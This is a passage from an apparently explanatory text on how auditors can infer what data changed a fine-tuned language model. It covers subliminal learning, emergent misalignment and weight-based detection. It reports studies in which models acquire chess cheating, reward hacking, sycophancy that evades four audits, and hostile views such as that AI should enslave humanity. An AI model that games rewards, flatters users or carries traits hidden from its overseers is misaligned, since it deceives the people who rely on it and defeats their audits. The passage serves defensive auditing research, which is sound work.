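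The results depended on which tokens counted in the training loss. The table gives the average error for Llama 3 over the three shares, in percentage points.

| Method | Loss on the doctor's answers only | Loss on the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for the percentage | 13.0 | 12.7 |
| Generation | 14.5 | 1.1 |
| Word frequency | 8.8 | 3.9 |
| Always answering 50% | 13.3 | 13.3 |

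Patients usually reveal their sex in their own messages. A model trained on whole conversations learns to write such messages, so the patients it invents resemble the real ones. Training only on the answers does less to change how the model writes patients' messages, so the base model's habits remain. For example, the original Llama 1 made 64% of its patients female. After the model was trained only on the answers in data with 30% women, the generation method estimated about 67%. An auditor should therefore run the same count on the base model. If both models give the same share, the estimate may provide no information about the training data.

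The base model's existing tendencies also affected the estimates for medical conditions. About 10.6% of the conversations in a larger dataset concerned childbirth, but the original Llama 3 generated text about it only 0.3% of the time. Even after training on whole conversations, the childbirth estimate had an error of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for mental disorders and 1.8 for digestive disorders. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) reports that alignment training protects against these methods. If a developer used such training after fine-tuning on the chats, each condition's share might be harder to estimate.

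For the purchasing assistant, the auditor could have both versions write many staff requests and count how many concern laboratory equipment. A large increase would suggest that the training loss included staff messages, which would hint at the training method as well as the subject. No increase would be ambiguous, because the developer might have trained the assistant only on its answers.

### Was the dataset the cause?

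Convincing evidence that the assistant trained on the brochures would not prove that the brochures caused its preference for the supplier. Membership tests detect whether a model has become more familiar with particular wording, and a model can memorise a quotation number without changing which supplier it recommends. The preference could have come entirely from users' ratings of chats that also contained the brochures. A negative result doesn't rule out the brochures as the cause, because the assistant may have learned their message without retaining the details of their wording.

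The auditor can train a copy of the original assistant on the brochures and see whether a preference for the supplier appears, but only a developer who still had the data could retrain without the brochures and see whether the preference disappeared. The amount of training matters, because almost any favourable text about the supplier might create a preference after enough passes.

The membership test could help set that amount. The auditor could train the copy on half of the brochures, keep the other half as comparison texts, and stop when the gap between the halves matches the gap measured for the real assistant, 0.03 per token in the example above. If the copy's probability of naming the supplier has risen from 2% to 4% by then, while the real assistant's is 30%, something else probably caused most of the preference. This conclusion would be uncertain, because months of later training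 could have erased much of the brochures' wording from the real assistant but not the preference. The measured gap would then understate how much the assistant once learned from the brochures.

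## When the change looks nothing like its cause

Most of the methods described so far find what a changed model now does or talks about. An investigator can describe that change correctly and still be wrong about the data that caused it, because the data may have been about something else. For example, a model can learn to express a love of owls from lists of numbers, or to recommend crimes from faulty computer code.

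### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that one language model can pass a preference to another through unrelated text, an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on these lists alone. The student then answered "owl" more often when asked for its favourite animal. The effect occurred when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

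The size of the effect depends on how the student is trained and prompted. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen students on 10,000 lists from a teacher with a preference for wolves. The model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training, and afterwards in 20.8% with a rank-8 adapter, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. Full fine-tuning produced no effect in their tests. The effect also depended on using the same system prompt (the standing instruction that opens every conversation) as in training. Without it, the rank-32 student named the wolf only 12.9% of the time. An auditor who tests the purchasing assistant without the company's usual system prompt could therefore miss a preference acquired this way.

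Students can pick up behaviors and skills from a teacher, as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026), a teacher that cheats at computer chess wrote lists of numbers. Students trained on the lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Another teacher had learned to count the letters in a phrase. A student trained on its answers to unrelated questions improved at counting from 27.3% to 44.1%. A student trained on the original model's answers to the same questions scored 26.6%, so the improvement must have come from the teacher's wording and not from the extra training.

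Reward scores can also pass on a preference. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trains only on its own answers, scored by a judge model with a hidden preference, and acquires that preference. The paper reports no detectable transfer from judges built on a different model. Thumbs-up clicks from human staff are therefore unlikely to pass on a preference this way, but scores from another copy of the assistant might.

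### Why unrelated text can carry a preference

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for a single training step, which Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, develops further. Let the student start at θ0 and the teacher have weights θ0 + Δ_T, where Δ_T is the change that gave the teacher its preference. For an input x, let J be the matrix that gives how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. If Δ_T is small, the teacher's outputs on x differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. One step of training the student to match them, with a squared-error loss, is then

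step = η JᵀJ Δ_T

and its dot product with Δ_T is η‖JΔ_T‖², which is never negative. So whatever x is about, imitating the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or, at worst, at right angles to that direction. If the two models had started from different weights, their outputs would differ for many reasons besides Δ_T, and the argument would fail.

The two-weight model used earlier, with prediction w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, shows that the argument guarantees movement towards the teacher's weights but not towards its outputs on every input. Suppose the student starts at (0, 0) and Δ_T is (2, 1). On x = (1, −1), the teacher outputs 1 and the student 0, so the student's step is η(1, −1). Its dot product with Δ_T is η, so the student has moved towards the teacher. But on the input (0, 1), where the teacher outputs 1, the student's output has moved from 0 to −η, away from the teacher's.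 If the batch also includes x = (1, 1), on which the teacher outputs 3, the combined step is η(1, −1) + 3η(1, 1) = η(4, 2), exactly along Δ_T. Varied inputs therefore help the student match the teacher, but they also create a problem for the investigator, because the student's weight difference now points along a change produced by data that the student never saw.

The argument doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, where the teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its prompt. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain this case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love an animal has roughly the same effect on the teacher as adding one constant vector to its activations, and the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students acquired almost none of the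 preference. The explanation also predicts which preferences will transfer. They tested 16 animals on Qwen. For four of them, adding the vector never made the model name the animal, and none of those four preferences transferred.

A preliminary note by Long and Paulo (2026), *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, reports that random numbers can instill a preference without a teacher model. They trained a small Llama model on uniformly random numbers, after estimating whether training on each number would push the model towards or away from answering "elephant". They left the 27% that pushed hardest away from "elephant" out of the loss but kept them in the text. The share of answers naming the elephant rose from 17% to 80%, while leaving out numbers at random had almost no effect. The numbers that worked best differed between models and even between training runs.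 An investigator who recovered every list of numbers would find nothing about elephants in them, and would also need to know which numbers had counted in the loss.

### Finding the preference but not the numbers

An investigator can often detect the preference itself. The Activation Difference Lens produced "cat" for a model trained on number lists, and LoRAcles can detect subliminal learning as well. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, did it from the weight difference with a "weight lens", which needs neither training data nor comparison models. For each candidate word w, they compute a direction τ_w, the base model's activation for that word minus the average for the other candidates, scaled to length 1. The word's score is

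s(w) = ‖τ_wᵀΔW₁‖² + ‖τ_wᵀΔW₂‖² + …

where the sum covers the matrices that write to the model's running activations. A high score means that the update can push activations strongly along the word's direction.

The researchers tried this on 30 students trained on numbers from teachers with a preference for one of three animals or three colours. Among 12,688 English words, the preferred animal or colour ranked first for 24 students and in the top ten for all of them. For the cat students, "kitten" came first. The scores also perfectly separated students with a preference from students trained on ordinary number lists. Comparing the models' answers worked much less well. Ranking 30 possible answers by the rise in their log-probability put the right one first for only 5 students, compared with 25 for the weight lens.

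An auditor might conclude from these results that the students had read about cats. The candidate list contained only English words, so the lens could not have pointed to numbers.

A student's answers can even fail to show whether its teacher loved or hated something. Students of teachers that *hated* cats named the cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of cat-loving teachers (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). The difference was clearer in the weights. In a version of the lens that used all the layers, "disgusting" was the top word for all 19 students whose teachers hated something and for none of the 30 whose teachers loved something. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colours and found that a teacher's preference can also raise a student's preference for a similar colour more than for the teacher's own.

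Madl removed a company's name from the training targets, but the student model's probability for the name still rose about 2,500-fold, to 0.40 on average, because tokens with similar representations carried the preference. A scan for tokens with unusually raised probabilities can detect this, but some traits have no obvious word to find. Madl also trained students to learn sycophancy from a teacher, leaving words of agreement and correction out of the loss. The students acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect, and four kinds of audit failed to detect it.

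Training a model on lists of numbers should make it better at predicting such lists. Blank and colleagues found that student models predicted their teacher's sequences better than the base model did. An investigator could compute log-ratios for many kinds of text, such as recipes, code, order forms and lists of numbers, to see where the changed model has improved most. If a model's outputs show a preference for owls but it has improved most on lists of numbers, the lists are a plausible source of that preference.

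### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes. According to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. The rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the 20% comes from eight selected questions and that the rate was 6% on a broader set of 48.

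Many other kinds of training have a similar effect. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lists bad medical advice, risky financial advice, dangerous sports recommendations, and RL in which a model learns to cheat its reward. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found misalignment rates between 17% and 35% for four models, each trained on three harmful datasets.

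An investigator can infer little about the training data from the rate of misaligned answers alone. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selection of 5% of the harmful examples made up to 60% of answers misaligned, while another selection of the same size gave 20%. The rate may say more about how strongly the model learned the narrow behaviour. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) found that a behaviour's rate inside the training domain predicts its rate outside it, and that Qwen and Llama models follow roughly the same curve. Longer training or a higher learning rate mostly moves a model along this curve. Fine-tuning only the later layers changes the curve, so an investigator working backwards from the outside rate would have to check for that.

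### What misaligned models have in common

If models harmed by different data change in the same way internally, the shared change hides the cause. Suppose training on medical advice shifts a model's activations by (3, 1, 0) and training on financial advice shifts them by (3, 0, 1). The cosine between the two shifts is 9/10 = 0.9, so they look almost the same. Subtracting the shared part, (3, 0, 0), leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are at right angles. An investigator with several misaligned comparison models could estimate the shared part by averaging their shifts, then examine what is left.

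There is good evidence that models trained on different kinds of bad advice change partly in the same way. Nadaf found a cosine similarity of 0.90 between directions in independently trained medical, financial and sports models, compared with 0.11 expected by chance. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) ranked the attention heads (small components that move information between tokens) by their role in the misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Replacing the output of each model's top five heads with the base model's reduced misalignment from 39% to 23% for medical advice, from 51% to 13% for finance and from 42% to 11% for sports.

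But in all three datasets, users ask for advice and get bad answers. Li and colleagues extended the comparison to other formats. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the misalignment directions of models with the same base model.

| Base model | Training data compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
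| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and odd tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and odd tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, are harmless, yet their direction is as close to that of dangerous medical advice as the direction of financial advice is. The direction therefore seems to reveal the format of the training data better than its subject or harmfulness. Format also matters in practice. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised that model's misalignment to 15.3%.

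Researchers disagree about what the shared part is. Nadaf thinks training draws on a "persona" already present in the original model. Removing the relevant directions from the activations throughout training reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing random directions changed nothing. However, this also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it doesn't show that the persona affects only the broad one. Li and colleagues object that a model with an evil persona should be evil everywhere, while these models are worst on prompts similar to their training data. For 12 combinations of model and dataset, they measured how far each of 822 prompts was from the training prompts in the base model's activations. The correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the answers averaged −0.73. Four models that were instead told to be evil in a system prompt showed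 no consistent pattern.

Investigators could use this pattern to look for the cause by running the changed model on thousands of varied prompts, collecting those with the worst answers, and checking what the prompts have in common. Li and colleagues started from known data and studied the resulting behaviour, so the method still needs a test on models whose data the investigator doesn't know. It might also reveal only the format of the training data. For the advice datasets, open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data whatever their subject.

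The Activation Difference Lens provides further evidence that the remainder is informative. It found words like "stocks" in a model made broadly harmful by training on financial advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour in models trained on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could have very different profiles. A profile could help identify the dataset if it stays the same between training runs. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for doubt, because it found that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but that this depended largely on differences in answer length. An investigator could easily mistake an effect of length for an effect of subject.

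### Harmless facts and changes of framing

Harmless data can also change a model broadly. One example is the model that learned old German names for cities and then brought up German nationalism. In another, Betley and colleagues trained a model on outdated names for birds, and it sometimes answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century. *Position* (2026) reports misalignment in 5.9% of coherent answers after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. Both rates are above the 4.0% that another study found after training on deliberately harmful code. A few hostile answers are therefore weak evidence that a model's training data was hostile or harmful.

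Conversely, almost the same data can have different effects. When Betley and colleagues presented the insecure code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The two framings may leave only faintly different traces. Nadaf compared the first training step on each version and found that the ordinary framing pushed the model harder towards misaligned answers, but only by about 7% of the push they shared. After training, the expected difference in behaviour didn't appear. Misalignment was 1.8% to 5.2% with the ordinary framing and 4.5% to 8.0% with the educational one. Nadaf's result comes from one 14-billion-parameter model with low misalignment rates overall, so it doesn't refute the original finding, but it suggests that the effect of framing varies between models.

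The effect of new training can also depend on earlier training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes models trained in two stages, first to change their default behaviour and then to behave differently after a particular opening to the prompt. The first stage made the second behaviour spread further to other prompts, even though the two behaviours were different. If an assistant is retrained every few days, training on an exchange in June might therefore have a broader effect than training on the same exchange in March.

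### Four histories of one preference

The auditor's four explanations for the purchasing assistant's preference were advertising text, copied orders, users' ratings, and training with no visible connection to suppliers. The table shows the traces each would probably leave, judging by the experiments in this and earlier sections. No single experiment has compared all four.

| History | Text that became more probable | Size of the weight change | Other clues |
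|---|---|---|---|
| Brochures as plain text | Slogans, contact details, whole sentences from the brochures | Usually large | The assistant may invent staff messages that contain advertising |
| Completed orders as demonstrations | Order layouts, quotation numbers | Usually large | The preference is strongest for requests that resemble past orders |
| Ratings, through DPO or RL | Answers that recommend the supplier, in the assistant's usual style | Often small, with many weights unchanged | Under RL, the effective rank of an adapter may fall during training, if checkpoints survive |
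| Unconnected text | The format of that text, such as number lists | Depends on the method | The preference may disappear under a different system prompt |

Brochures and completed orders should be the easiest to separate, because they contain different wording. If the auditor has copies of both, the membership tests in the previous section apply. They are much harder to separate if the developer computed the training loss only on the assistant's answers. The brochures would then have been part of the prompt, and the assistant would have learned only from its replies to them, which might look much like ordinary recommendations.

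Whether orders can be distinguished from ratings depends on how the developer used the ratings. DPO or RL would probably leave the traces listed in the table. But if the developer trained the assistant to copy only the answers that users liked, and those answers were the completed orders, then the training examples are the same in both histories, and so is Δ. The ratings only determined which examples went into the training set, so no analysis of the weights can recover them.

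Training on ratings and training on unconnected text could be just as hard to tell apart. The developer might have trained one copy of the assistant on ratings, had it write thousands of replies about travel, and trained the present assistant on those replies. By the one-step argument, the present assistant's weight difference would then point partly along the first copy's. If the auditor trained a comparison model on ratings, its update might have a positive cosine with Δ, which would seem to confirm that the assistant itself had been trained on ratings. The only clue to the real training data would be the improvement in predicting travel replies, which would not look suspicious because staff do ask the assistant about travel.

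The auditor can sometimes find out what the assistant responds to without knowing how it learned this. They could describe an invented supplier that delivers a day sooner and ask for a recommendation. If the assistant switches to the new supplier, it has probably learned to favor fast delivery rather than the old supplier's name. Training on brochures full of slogans would then be less likely, but the assistant could have learned the preference from user ratings that rewarded fast delivery or from orders in which users chose it.

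The auditor could test the traces in the table on comparison models that acquired the same preference in known ways, to see which traces are reliable. The auditor can invent reasonable training data for the first three histories, but the fourth could have happened in too many ways to cover. For that one, it would help more to ask the developer whether any of the training text or scores came from another copy of the assistant. If none did, that rules out subliminal learning from another copy, but not other unexpected side effects.
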